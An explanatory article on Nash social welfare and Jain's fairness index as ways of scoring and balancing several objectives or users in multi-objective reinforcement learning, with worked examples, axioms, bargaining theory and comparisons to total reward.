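# Nash social welfare and Jain's fairness index as criteria for balancing several objectives in learned policies

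## Why might the sum of rewards be the wrong goal?

Nash social welfare and Jain's fairness index are two ways of scoring a list of rewards. Researchers in reinforcement learning use them to judge programs that have several objectives or serve several people. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In its textbook form, the reward is a single number, and the program should collect as much of it as possible. With several objectives there are several rewards, and somebody has to decide which combination is best. Both scores are of interest because the obvious choice, the largest total, can hide a very bad result for one of the objectives.

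### Rewards that come as a list

The usual model is the multi-objective Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state and the agent (the program making the choices) takes an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a reward vector, which is a list of n numbers, one for each objective. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, use the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. The state includes the water level, and an action sets the dam gates. The reward's entries track power output, the shortfall in irrigation water, and the risk of flooding. Storing water in spring for the irrigation season may flood the shore, so improving one objective often worsens another.

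A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. It may be random, though Hayes and colleagues point out that nobody living below a dam should accept a policy with some chance of draining the reservoir. An episode is one complete run of the task. The return for an objective is the sum of its rewards over the episode, often with later rewards discounted. The discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The return vector lists the returns for all n objectives. It varies randomly between episodes, so policies are usually compared by its average.

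Average returns rank all policies from worst to best when there is one objective, but not when there are two and each policy has a vector of average returns. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, note that one entry of the vector may improve while another gets worse, and that the vectors alone cannot settle which policy to prefer. Someone has to choose a function that turns the vector into a single number, and decide whether to apply it to the average over many episodes or to each episode separately. For most functions, these two methods give different results.

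Even without such a function, we can say that one outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good for every objective and strictly better for at least one. For example, (4, 4) dominates (4, 3), but neither (4, 4) nor (10, 0) dominates the other. An outcome is Pareto optimal when no objective can be improved without making another worse, and the Pareto front is the set of all such outcomes. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, remark that it is hard to think of a sensible criterion that would ever score a dominated outcome higher than the one that dominates it. That seems right, but Pareto optimality doesn't ensure balance, because an outcome that gives everything to one objective and nothing to the rest can also be Pareto optimal.

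### Goals of one user, interests of many

The entries of a return vector may represent goals of a single user, such as a delivery robot's speed and energy use, or the interests of different people, such as customers in different parts of a city. The two cases are easy to confuse because the mathematics is the same, but "fairness" means something different in each.

When all the objectives belong to one user, "fair" can only mean "balanced", and whether balance is desirable depends on that user's preferences. If a robot's owner cares a great deal about speed and hardly at all about energy, a policy that wastes energy is what the owner wants, and nobody is wronged. When the objectives are different people's returns, a low return is a bad outcome for someone, and another person's gain does not make up for it in the way that one person's later gain might make up for their own earlier loss. John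 Rawls objected that utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the greatest sum of satisfactions, ignores this difference between persons. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a healthcare policy that should improve patients' outcomes overall and also treat demographic groups equally. They warn that a weighted sum may severely cut some users' returns for the sake of overall efficiency.

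Hayes and colleagues open one section with the sentence "Objectives are not agents." They object to treating one user's goals as rival players and settling the trade-off between them by a vote or a Nash equilibrium (a situation in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, which is a different idea from Nash social welfare). The user may not want the resulting compromise, because some goals matter more than others and goals can interact. The same concern applies to fairness scores that treat all entries alike. When the entries are people, the argument for such a score is that it shouldn't matter who is listed first. That argument doesn't apply to speed and energy, so treating them alike needs another reason. Hayes and colleagues do accept that an altruistic agent can take other people's interests as its own objectives, and then it makes sense to ask whether the agent balances them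 fairly.

### Adding up, with or without weights

Total reward, which economists call utilitarian welfare, is the sum of the returns, and a utilitarian policy is one that maximises it. Linear weighting generalises this by multiplying each return by a fixed weight before adding, so that returns R₁, …, Rₙ get the score w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ, where the weights are positive and sum to 1. Equal weights rank policies in the same order as total reward does.

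The main attraction of linear weighting is convenience. A weighted sum of total rewards equals the total of the weighted rewards at each step, so one can apply the weights at every step and get an ordinary single-reward problem that every standard algorithm can handle. Mertens and colleagues point out that averaging over episodes before or after applying the weights gives the same result. Developers of language models want answers that are correct, helpful and safe all at once, and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls combining such objectives into one weighted number "the dominant practical workaround".

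A weighted sum of rewards is sometimes the right goal. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine that yields several minerals, which the owner sells at market prices. With those prices as weights, the weighted sum is the owner's revenue. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is more general. It states that everything we mean by goals comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Anyone who objects to the sum therefore has to show a case where it gives the wrong answer.

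*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compares a policy that gives two users returns of (10, 0) with one that gives them (4, 4). The first policy has the higher total reward, 10 to 8, but leaves the second user with nothing. The total depends only on how much reward there is, so (10, 0), (9, 1) and (5, 5) all have the same score.

Changing the weights can fix this case. If the weights sum to 1 and the first user's weight is w, then (10, 0) scores 10w and (4, 4) scores 4, so the even outcome is better whenever w is below 0.4. But if (0, 10) is also attainable, no weights make (4, 4) the best outcome, because giving everything to the user with the larger weight (or to either user, if the weights are equal) scores at least 5. Fan and colleagues give a similar example of a logistics company whose learned policy increases the number of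 deliveries but neglects some locations. When the engineers raise the weights on those locations, other locations suffer.

Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give a cleaner example, in which the neglect follows from the geometry of the problem. A robot taxi starts in one of two neighbourhoods and has three time slots left before it must recharge. A ride within a neighbourhood takes one slot and pays 1 to that neighbourhood. Driving across to the other neighbourhood also takes a slot and pays nothing. The taxi can stay where it is and give three rides, for a return vector of (3, 0). It can cross at once and give two rides on the other side, for (0, 2). Or it can give one ride, cross, and give another, for (1, 1). All of these are Pareto optimal among the fixed plans. Yet no choice of weights makes (1, 1) the best:

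- With weights w and 1 − w, the outcome (1, 1) always scores 1, while (3, 0) scores 3w and (0, 2) scores 2(1 − w).
- For (1, 1) to be at least as good as both, w must be at most 1/3 and also at least 1/2, which is impossible.

On a graph with one axis for each neighbourhood, (1, 1) lies below the straight line from (3, 0) to (0, 2). Whatever positive weights are used, one of those two endpoints has a higher weighted sum than (1, 1), so maximising the sum never selects it. Points like this lie in the concave parts of the Pareto front, and *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) makes the same point about training language models, where changing the weights cannot recover policies in those parts.

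However, the taxi could do better than (1, 1) on average by choosing at random each day, serving only the first neighbourhood with probability 0.4 and only the second with probability 0.6. Its average returns would be 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, both higher than 1. Roijers and colleagues discuss a similar case, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), and show that mixing the two extremes can dominate the middle option. So if only long-run averages matter and random policies are acceptable, (1, 1) is a poor choice, and it is not a flaw that linear weighting never selects it. The example does count against linear weighting when each day must be balanced on its own or when random choice is unacceptable.

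Even with random policies, no choice of weights makes the balanced mixture the single best policy. At w = 0.4, both extremes score 1.2, and so does every mixture of them, including the very lopsided ones. At any other w, one of the extremes scores higher than every mixture.

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) found this sort of neglect when they trained language models to be accurate, concise and clear on mathematics problems, using nine established ways of combining the objectives. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, every method that learned at all improved concision and clarity at the expense of accuracy. Their explanation is that a small training step improves an objective when that objective's reward tends to rise and fall with the combined score across the model's own answers. Easy objectives can dominate that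 score, and a harder one then stalls or declines.

Addition does not explain all of this. Several of the failing methods were not plain weighted sums, and the decline happened during training, whereas the taxi example concerns which outcome is best once training has succeeded. But on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, under the same training procedure, linear weighting was the only method that still sacrificed one objective for the others. One of the nine methods again failed to learn, and the rest improved all three objectives.

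### A choice between two actions

A still smaller problem is enough to compare total reward with its rivals. There are two objectives and two actions, and each episode consists of a single choice. Action A pays (1, 4) and action B pays (3, 1). A policy is then just a number x between 0 and 1, the probability of taking A. The average return for the first objective is x × 1 + (1 − x) × 3, and for the second it is x × 4 + (1 − x) × 1, so the average return vector is

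(3 − 2x, 1 + 3x).

Raising x always lowers the first entry and raises the second, so every policy is Pareto optimal. Pareto optimality therefore cannot be used to choose among them.

The total is (3 − 2x) + (1 + 3x) = 4 + x, which is largest at x = 1, so the utilitarian policy always takes A. Its total is 5, but the first objective gets only 1, the least that any policy gives it. Shifting probability towards A takes two units from the first objective for every three it adds to the second, so the total rises however little the first objective has left.

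Weighting the objectives works much as it did in the taxi example. With weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, the score is 1 + 2w + (3 − 5w)x. The best policy always takes A if w is below 0.6 and always takes B if w is above 0.6. At exactly 0.6, every x scores 2.2, so no value of w singles out a policy between the two extremes.

Is always taking A a mistake? If the two numbers are euros going into the same account, it plainly isn't. If they are the returns of two patients or two neighbourhoods, many people would want at least to see how the total divides before agreeing to it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, a method for learning fair policies from recorded data, accordingly report two other scores beside the total. For returns R₁, …, Rₙ they are:

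- **Nash social welfare**, which favours returns that are both high and balanced: R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ, or equivalently, for positive returns, log R₁ + log R₂ + … + log Rₙ.
- **Jain's fairness index**, which measures only how even the returns are: (R₁ + … + Rₙ)² / (n × (R₁² + … + Rₙ²)).

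## What does Nash social welfare measure?

In the two-action problem, always taking A gives returns of (1, 4), whose product is 4. Always taking B gives (3, 1), whose product is 3. A policy that takes A with probability x has average returns of 3 − 2x and 1 + 3x, so its Nash social welfare is

(3 − 2x)(1 + 3x) = 3 + 7x − 6x².

The product of the average returns is largest at x = 7/12, where the returns are about (1.833, 2.75) and the product is about 5.04. So the Nash-optimal policy takes A a little more often than B, while the utilitarian policy takes A every time.

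### Three ways to write it

Researchers write Nash social welfare as the product of the returns, the sum of their logarithms, or the n-th root of the product, which is the geometric mean. For positive returns, all three forms rank policies in the same order because roots and logarithms are increasing functions.

The geometric mean is the easiest to interpret because it is in the same units as a return. At the optimum above it is √5.04, so by this criterion (1.833, 2.75) is as good as a return of about 2.25 on each objective.

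In the logarithmic form, the slope of log R is 1/R, so a small gain counts four times as much for an objective whose return is 1 as for one whose return is 4. Near the optimum, Nash social welfare therefore behaves like a weighted sum in which each objective's weight is proportional to 1/R. In the running example those weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the weights at which linear weighting gave every policy the same score. The product can still have a single best policy because its weights change when the returns change.

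Under Nash social welfare, equal percentage changes in returns count equally, so raising a return from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising one from 100 to 200. Doubling one return and halving another leaves the product of the returns unchanged, so (1, 4) and (2, 2) are equally good. Similarly, a 1% gain for one objective offsets a loss of about 1% for another.

### The condition at the optimum

If random policies are acceptable, the attainable average return vectors form a convex set, meaning that the line segment between any two of them stays inside the set. We can reach a point on the segment by choosing at random, before each episode, which of the two policies to follow.

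Let R* be the return vector of a Nash-optimal policy, with every entry positive, and let R be any other attainable vector. Take a small step from R* towards R, of length t times the whole distance. At t = 0 the sum of logarithms changes at the rate

(R₁ − R₁*)/R₁* + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ*)/Rₙ*.

This must be zero or less, because otherwise a short enough step would raise Nash social welfare and R* would not be the best vector. Each term is the relative change in one return, so the condition means that no switch of policy has relative gains that add up to more than its relative losses. The mathematician Frank Kelly introduced this condition as proportional fairness in the late 1990s, in work on sharing capacity in communication networks.

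In the running example, switching from the Nash-optimal policy to always taking A lowers the first return by 45.5% and raises the second by 45.5%. Switching to always taking B raises the first by 63.6% and lowers the second by 63.6%. In both cases, the percentage changes sum to zero.

Conversely, any vector that satisfies the condition against every alternative has the largest product, because log y is never more than y − 1. But if random policies aren't allowed, there may be no vector that satisfies the condition. Suppose the only policies are always choosing A and always choosing B. Switching from A to B changes the returns by +200% and −75%, and switching back changes them by −67% and +300%. Both sums are positive, so neither policy is proportionally fair, even though A has the larger product.

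### Each objective's guaranteed share

A guarantee for every single objective follows in one line. Adding n to both sides of the condition turns it into

R₁/R₁* + … + Rₙ/Rₙ* ≤ n,

and if no return is negative, no single term can exceed n, so Rᵢ* is at least Rᵢ/n.

This holds for every attainable R, including the one that is best for objective i. A Nash-optimal policy therefore achieves at least 1/n of the maximum attainable for each objective. Choosing one of the n objectives uniformly at random in each episode, and optimizing only that one, would guarantee the same fraction on average.

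In the running example, the first objective can get at most 3 and the second at most 4. The Nash-optimal returns of 1.833 and 2.75 exceed half of these maximums (1.5 and 2), while the utilitarian policy gives the first objective only 1. The guarantee requires randomized policies, though. If the only choices are always A and always B, A has the larger product, and the first objective gets only a third of its maximum.

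The share can be exactly 1/n, as in Peng and colleagues' example of a robot taxi that chooses between returns of (3, 0) and (0, 2) in two neighbourhoods. If the taxi stays in the first neighbourhood with probability p, the product of the average returns is 3p × 2(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. The average returns are then (1.5, 1), which are unequal, but each is half the maximum for its neighbourhood. The taxi would have to spend more days in the second neighbourhood, where it earns less, to get equal returns of 1.2 each.

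Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, state the guarantee relative to max-min welfare, which is the return of the worst-served objective. They prove that a Nash-optimal policy gives each agent at least 1/n of what the max-min policy would, and their derivation gives the same bound against any other policy. To show that no larger fraction can be guaranteed, they construct a problem with two actions. With two agents, for example, the first action gives returns of (0.01, 1) and the second gives (0.1, 0.1). The max-min policy always takes the second action. The Nash-optimal policy takes each action half the time, for returns of (0.055, 0.55), which is 55% of each agent's maximum. Replacing 0.1 with ever smaller numbers, and 0.01 with their squares, lowers the 55% towards 50%, the 1/n bound for two agents.

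The same problem shows that max-min welfare has no such guarantee. It leaves the second agent with a tenth of what it could have had, to protect 0.045 for the first. Whether the second agent loses too much depends on what the numbers represent. If the first agent is near starvation, 0.045 may matter more than anything the second could gain.

### Nash's bargainers

The product is named after the mathematician John Nash, who was studying bargaining rather than looking for a measure of fairness across society. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two rational people with equal bargaining skill should expect to get out of a deal. Each has a utility function, which assigns a number to every prospect so that the utility of a lottery is the average utility of its prizes. The function has no natural zero or unit, because if u describes someone's preferences, so does au + b for any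 positive a. Nash set the zero at the outcome in which the two don't cooperate, which later writers call the disagreement point, but left the unit arbitrary.

Nash then set three conditions on the solution. No other available deal may be better for both people. If the two would settle on a certain deal, they should still settle on it when some of the other deals are ruled out. If the set of possible deals is symmetric between them, they should gain equally.

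To prove that only the product meets these conditions, we choose units that put the deal with the largest product of gains at (1, 1). Then no available deal has gains summing to more than 2, because a short step from (1, 1) towards such a deal would raise the product. This is the proportional-fairness condition for two people. So all the available deals fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side along the line where the gains sum to 2. If every deal in the square were available, the first and third conditions would select (1, 1). By the second condition, (1, 1) remains the solution when only the original deals are available.

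In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, so Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so including it lowers the total gain from 18 to 17. But it cuts Bill's gain by a seventh, from 14 to 12, and raises Jack's by a quarter, from 4 to 5, so the product of their gains rises from 56 to 60.

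This is a reasonable model of bargaining, but the result isn't necessarily just. Nash's symmetry condition expresses equal bargaining skill, not what people deserve. The solution also favors people who would do better without an agreement. Suppose that the two returns in the running example belong to two people, and that without an agreement the first would get 1 and the second nothing. The product of their gains is then (2 − 2x)(1 + 3x), which is largest at x = 1/3, where the returns are (2.33, 2). Compared with the solution when both would get nothing without an agreement, the first person's return is 0.5 higher and the second person's is 0.75 lower. Users of Nash social welfare in reinforcement learning usually take a return of zero as everyone's disagreement point, often without mentioning it.

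In *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979), Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura extended the Nash product from bargaining to ethics by using it to rank outcomes for a whole society. Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, credits them with proving that this is the only ranking that satisfies a set of classical axioms without comparing one person's utility with another's.

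### Four axioms for policies

Mandal and Gan adapted that proof to reinforcement learning. They consider any measure that takes a policy and the agents' reward functions and assigns a score, and they propose four axioms for it:

1. Pareto optimality: if one policy gives every agent at least as much as another, and gives some agent more, it scores higher.
2. Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality: for two policies, divide each agent's return under the first by the same agent's return under the second. Any other pair of policies with the same ratios, even with different reward functions, must rank in the same order.
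3. Anonymity: relabelling the agents doesn't change the score.
4. Continuity: if a policy's score lies between those of two others, some mixture of those two has exactly that score.

The mixture in the fourth axiom is a mixture of occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state-action pair. Average returns are linear in these frequencies but generally not in the policy's action probabilities.

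Mandal and Gan prove that if every state offers at least four actions, any measure that satisfies all four axioms is an increasing function of Nash social welfare, so it ranks policies as the product does. Their proof translates policies into lists of numbers. To compare vectors x and y, it sets rewards so that always taking one action yields x at each step and always taking another yields y. The second axiom ensures that the choice of actions doesn't affect the comparison. Continuity then guarantees that every vector has an equally good one whose entries are all the same, and that common entry serves as the vector's score. The second axiom also implies that multiplying the same entry of two vectors by the same positive number never changes their order. A 1976 lemma by the economist Dale Osborne shows that such a score must be an increasing function of a product of powers, x₁ to the power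 c₁ times x₂ to the power c₂ and so on, and anonymity makes all the exponents equal.

A quicker argument, which doesn't use continuity, also shows why the axioms lead to the product. By anonymity, (2, 1) and (1, 2) are equally good. Doubling the second entry of both gives (2, 2) and (1, 4), which must also be equally good by the second axiom. The same steps with any positive number T in place of 2 show that multiplying one return by T and dividing another by T never changes the score. By repeating this, we can turn any vector of positive returns into an equally good one of the form (P, 1, …, 1), where P is the product of the original returns. Pareto optimality then ranks a larger P higher.

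Mandal and Gan check two other criteria against the axioms. Max-min welfare violates Pareto optimality because it gives (1, 1) and (1, 2) the same score. Generalized Gini welfare sorts the returns from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the lowest return. It satisfies Pareto optimality if all the weights are positive. But both criteria violate the second axiom. In one of their examples, the first policy gives two agents average rewards of (0.5, 0.5) per step, and the second gives them (0.75, 0.375). Multiplying the second agent's rewards by four changes these vectors to (0.5, 2) and (0.75, 1.5). The ratio of the first policy's reward to the second's is still 2/3 for the first agent and 4/3 for the second.

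| Criterion | First policy, before | Second policy, before | First policy, after | Second policy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min welfare | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Generalized Gini welfare (weights 0.8 and 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Total reward | 1 | 1.125 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Nash social welfare | 0.25 | 0.281 | 1 | 1.125 |

Max-min welfare and generalized Gini welfare both rank the first policy higher before the change and the second policy higher after it. Total reward ranks the second policy higher before the change and the first policy higher after it. Only the product ranks the second policy higher both times.

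### Must only ratios count?

The uniqueness theorem depends mostly on its second axiom, which has the misleading name independence of irrelevant alternatives. That name usually means that the ranking of two outcomes should not depend on which other outcomes are available. Total reward and max-min welfare satisfy this condition because each computes an outcome's score from that outcome alone. Mandal and Gan's version also requires that only the ratios between returns count, which rules out the competing criteria.

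Scale invariance makes sense for Nash's bargainers because their utilities have no common unit. It is meaningless to say that the ball is worth more to Bill than to Jack, and a solution that changed with the choice of units would be arbitrary. Similar reasoning applies when a designer has set the reward scales for different objectives by hand and could just as well have made one of them ten times larger.

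The axiom is much harder to accept when the returns measure the same thing for everyone. Suppose they are two patients' remaining years of life. Moving from (1, 40) to (2, 20) leaves the product at 40, so by this criterion one extra year for the first patient makes up for twenty lost by the second. A utilitarian would object that the loss is twenty times the gain. Someone who cares only about the worst-off patient would also object, because they would prefer (2, 20) to (1, 40). Both compare the patients in a way that the axiom forbids but that makes sense for years of life. The theorem therefore gives a strong reason to use the product only when returns have no common unit.

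Ratios also need a meaningful zero. Nash used the disagreement point as zero, but in reinforcement learning the zero often depends on arbitrary choices in the reward function.

Anonymity is also questionable when the returns measure one user's goals, such as a delivery robot's speed and energy use. Without anonymity, Osborne's lemma still implies a product of powers, and the robot's owner could give speed a larger exponent than energy use.

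### Transfers and indivisible goods

Another common argument for the product is that it satisfies the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle. Under this principle, moving some reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one should raise welfare, provided that the amount is smaller than the gap between them. For example, moving one unit from the second entry of (1, 4) to the first gives (2, 3), which raises the product from 4 to 6. Fan and colleagues point out, however, that every generalised mean with p below 1 also satisfies the principle. A generalised mean averages the p-th powers of the returns and then takes the p-th root. Nash social welfare is the limit as p approaches 0, so the principle rules out total reward (p = 1) but does not single out the product. Ghosh adds that a transfer does not raise the product if the poorer side's relative gain is well below the richer side's relative loss.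 From (2, 4), for instance, increasing the first return by 25% raises the product only if the second falls by less than 20%.

Nash social welfare has a more distinctive property when dividing goods that cannot be split, such as houses or places on a course. Some envy is often unavoidable in these problems, because with one house and two people, someone gets nothing. In *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues proved that maximising the product of utilities always gives a division that is envy-free up to one good, meaning that if one person envies another's bundle, removing a single good from it ends the envy. The result assumes that each person values a bundle at the sum of the values of its goods.

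*Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) shows that only the product does this, even by a much looser standard. The result covers rules that maximise a continuous, strictly increasing function of people's utilities, in problems where some division gives everyone something of value. The looser standard requires either that removing k goods would end anyone's envy of another person, or that nobody is more than k goods short of a 1/n share by their own valuation. For any number of people n and any fixed k, only rules equivalent to maximising the product meet either requirement in every such problem.

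Celine and colleagues' proof leads back to proportional fairness. Suppose n people divide nL identical goods, where L is very large and each good is worth xᵢ/L to person i. Each person must receive at least L − k goods, so as L grows, the utilities under the chosen division approach x₁, …, xₙ. Any other division of the goods gives utilities y₁, …, yₙ whose ratios yᵢ/xᵢ also sum to n, because the number of goods is fixed. The function being maximised must therefore be at least as high at x as at every such y. The proof applies this inequality many times in tiny steps, each raising one person's utility by a small percentage and lowering another's by the same percentage. In the limit, multiplying one utility by T and dividing another by T leaves the function unchanged, a property that also follows from Mandal and Gan's axioms.

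This argument provides only partly independent support, even though it never assumes that only ratios count. Envy and fair shares both depend on how each person values the available bundles, and multiplying all of one person's valuations by ten changes neither, so these definitions of fairness already do not depend on units. Someone who thinks that a scarce medicine should go to the patient who would gain the most years from it will not accept a 1/n share of the doses as the standard.

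The result also depends on allowing valuations that are not whole numbers. When they are all whole numbers, another rule also guarantees envy-freeness up to one good. It gives a person with utility u a score of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/u and maximises the sum of these scores. Celine and colleagues note that this rule can give higher total utility.

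## What does Jain's fairness index measure?

Unlike Nash social welfare, Jain's fairness index measures only evenness. Rajendra Jain, Dah-Ming Chiu and William Hawe proposed it in 1984 at the Digital Equipment Corporation for systems in which many users share a limited resource, such as network capacity.

Jain's fairness index measures how close users are to having equal amounts of a chosen quantity. Jain, Chiu and Hawe separated this measurement from the choice of quantity, at a time when most studies simply called a sharing scheme fair or unfair. The choice can change the result completely. In their simple model of a network path, all users have the same response time, so the index for response time is always 1. But a user's throughput (the data delivered per second) is proportional to the number of packets that user may have in transit at once, so the index for throughput can be much lower.

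### Four requirements and a formula

Jain, Chiu and Hawe wanted a measure that works for any number of users, doesn't depend on the unit of measurement, lies between 0 and 1, and is continuous, by which they meant that any slight change in the shares should change the measure. Each measure then in use failed at least one of these requirements. Suppose three users get 1, 3 and 5 dollars. The variance is 4 in dollars but 40,000 in cents. The smallest share divided by the largest is 1/5 in either unit, but it stays at 1/5 if the middle user gets 4 dollars instead of 3. The coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, doesn't depend on the unit, but it has no fixed upper limit, so it is hard to say how unfair a given value is.

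Jain's fairness index is the square of the sum of the returns, divided by n times the sum of their squares, where n is the number of users. For three users with returns of 1, 3 and 5, the index is 9² / (3 × 35), or about 0.77, whether the returns are measured in dollars or cents. It rises to about 0.79 if the middle user gets 4 instead of 3.

The index is closely related to the CV. If we divide its numerator and denominator by n², it becomes the squared mean divided by the mean of the squares. The mean of the squares equals the squared mean plus the variance (here the average squared deviation over all n returns), so

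index = mean² / (mean² + variance) = 1 / (1 + CV²).

The index therefore ranks return vectors in the opposite order to the CV. When all returns are equal, the CV is 0 and the index is 1. When one user gets everything, CV² is n − 1 and the index is 1/n, the lowest value possible if no return is negative.

In the two-action problem, always taking A gives returns of (1, 4). Their mean is 2.5 and their standard deviation is 1.5, so the CV is 0.6 and the index is 1/1.36, or about 0.74. Always taking B gives (3, 1), with an index of 0.8. The index ranks B above A, the reverse of the ranking by total reward and Nash social welfare. Among random policies, the index reaches its maximum of 1 when the probability of A is 0.4, because both returns are then 2.2. The Nash-optimal policy has an index of about 0.96.

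### The fraction of users served

If k of n users get equal shares and the rest get nothing, Jain's index is k/n. With shares of size a, the sum is ka and the sum of squares is ka², so the index is (ka)² / (n × ka²) = k/n. Jain, Chiu and Hawe imagined distributing 20 dollars among 100 people. Giving everyone 20 cents has an index of 1, while giving ten people 2 dollars each has an index of 0.1, so they called the second scheme 10% fair.

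This property is also why the formula uses squares. The r-th power of the mean, divided by the mean of the r-th powers, seems to satisfy all four requirements for any r above 1. But when k of n users share equally, it equals k/n to the power r − 1, so with cubes, serving half the users would score only 0.25. The choice of r = 2 is for convenience, and the index has no uniqueness theorem like the one Mandal and Gan proved for the Nash product. *A Mood Value for Fair Resource Allocations* (2017) mentions a later axiomatic theory of fairness, but its axioms are also satisfied by a whole family of measures, including Jain's index and the Atkinson index, a measure of inequality.

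The index can be read as the fraction of users served only when those users get equal shares. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, gives an example with ten items that a recommender system could show. If two users each see three items and no item appears twice, six of the ten items get equal exposure and the index is 0.6. If three users each see three items, six different items could also appear, with one shown three times, one twice and the other four once. The exposures then sum to 9 and their squares sum to 9 + 4 + 4 = 17, so the index is 81/(10 × 17), or 0.476, although 60% of the items get some exposure.

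If k of n users get anything, the index equals k/n times the index computed among those k users alone. In Rampisela's example, the index among the six exposed items is 81 / (6 × 17), or 0.794, and 0.6 × 0.794 = 0.476. The same value can therefore describe very different distributions. The index is 0.5 if five of ten people get equal shares and five get nothing, and also if nine people get 1 each and the tenth gets 6. Describing the second distribution as "fair to half the people" would make no sense, since nine of the ten get the same amount.

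Rampisela also warns that the best or worst score on a scale may be unattainable. Three users with three recommendations each provide only nine places for ten items, so the highest possible index is 0.9, and 0.476 is slightly closer to the best possible score than it appears. The same applies to policies. In the two-action problem, an index of 0.8 is the best available unless random policies are acceptable, in which case it is a poor result.

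Jain, Chiu and Hawe proved that when the largest return is at most K times the smallest, the index is at least 4K / (K + 1)². In their model, this guaranteed an index of at least 0.75 for throughput under IBM's network software at the time, which let the number of packets in transit vary by a factor of three between users. But a high index doesn't guarantee that the smallest return is anywhere near the largest.

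### More reward, lower index

The index depends only on the ratios between returns, so (0.5, 0.5) and (2, 2) both have an index of 1. The index is slightly higher for (0.5, 0.5) than for (2, 2.1), although both returns are about four times as large in the second case.

Raising one return can also lower the index. Let S be the sum of the returns and Q the sum of their squares, so that the index is S² / (nQ). Its slope with respect to the return Rᵢ is

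2S(Q − S × Rᵢ) / (nQ²),

which is negative whenever Rᵢ is greater than Q/S. For (1, 2) this threshold is 5/3, and the second return is already above it. Raising that return to 3 lowers the index from 9/10 to 16/20, or from 0.9 to 0.8, although nobody loses anything.

Jain, Chiu and Hawe called Q/S the "fair allocation mark" and saw nothing wrong with this behaviour, arguing that other users may become dissatisfied if a user already above the mark gets more. The behaviour is right for a measure of inequality, since (1, 3) is less equal than (1, 2). It also does little harm when users divide a fixed amount, because one user can then gain only if another loses. But a policy's returns have no fixed sum, and a better policy may raise one return without changing the others.

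*How to measure efficiency?* (Legrand and Touati, 2007) showed that if a criterion scores a dominated outcome above the outcome that dominates it, maximising the criterion selects the dominated outcome when only those two are available. For example, if a policy can achieve either (1, 2) or (1, 3), maximising Jain's index selects (1, 2). Allowing random policies doesn't help, because choosing (1, 3) with probability t gives an average of (1, 2 + t), and the index falls as t grows. A program trained to maximise the index alone may therefore learn to throw away reward for the better-served objective. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality: if equality matters for its own sake, making better-off people worse off is in one respect an improvement even when it helps nobody. Using the index as a constraint while maximising something else reduces this risk but doesn't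 remove it, because throwing away reward may be the only way to meet the constraint.

### One person with nothing

If 99 of 100 people have equal returns and the last person gets nothing, the index is 0.99. If half of the people have a return of 1 and the other half 1.25, the index is slightly lower, at 0.988, although most people would surely find the first distribution more troubling.

If any of n objectives has a return of zero, the index can be at most (n − 1)/n, because at most n − 1 objectives have a nonzero return. The more objectives there are, the less the index changes when the return on one of them falls to zero. With two objectives, an index above 0.5 rules out a zero return, but with 100 objectives the index has to be above 0.99.

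Nash social welfare is zero in all these cases. Floyd's guide for internet engineers, *Metrics for the Evaluation of Congestion Control Mechanisms* (2008), lists both measures and calls the product "particularly sensitive to segregation" because it is zero if any connection gets nothing.

The two measures also differ when no one has a return of zero. Both satisfy the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, but a transfer of a given size across a given gap raises the index by the same amount anywhere in the distribution. For example, if four people have returns of 1, 3, 100 and 102, moving one unit from the second person to the first lowers the sum of squares by 2, and so does moving one unit from the fourth to the third. Neither transfer changes the total, so both raise the index equally. The first transfer raises the product of the four returns by a third, while the second raises it by about 0.01%.

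De Vleeschauwer, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Rules for Low-Latency Multipath Congestion Control*, compared the index with the logarithmic form of Nash social welfare. They generated random divisions of a fixed total among 3 to 50 users and added a curve for two users. The two measures agreed closely when the index was above about 0.8. At lower values, the sum of logarithms penalised an allocation more heavily for starving a user, which they defined as giving a user less than 1% of the average.

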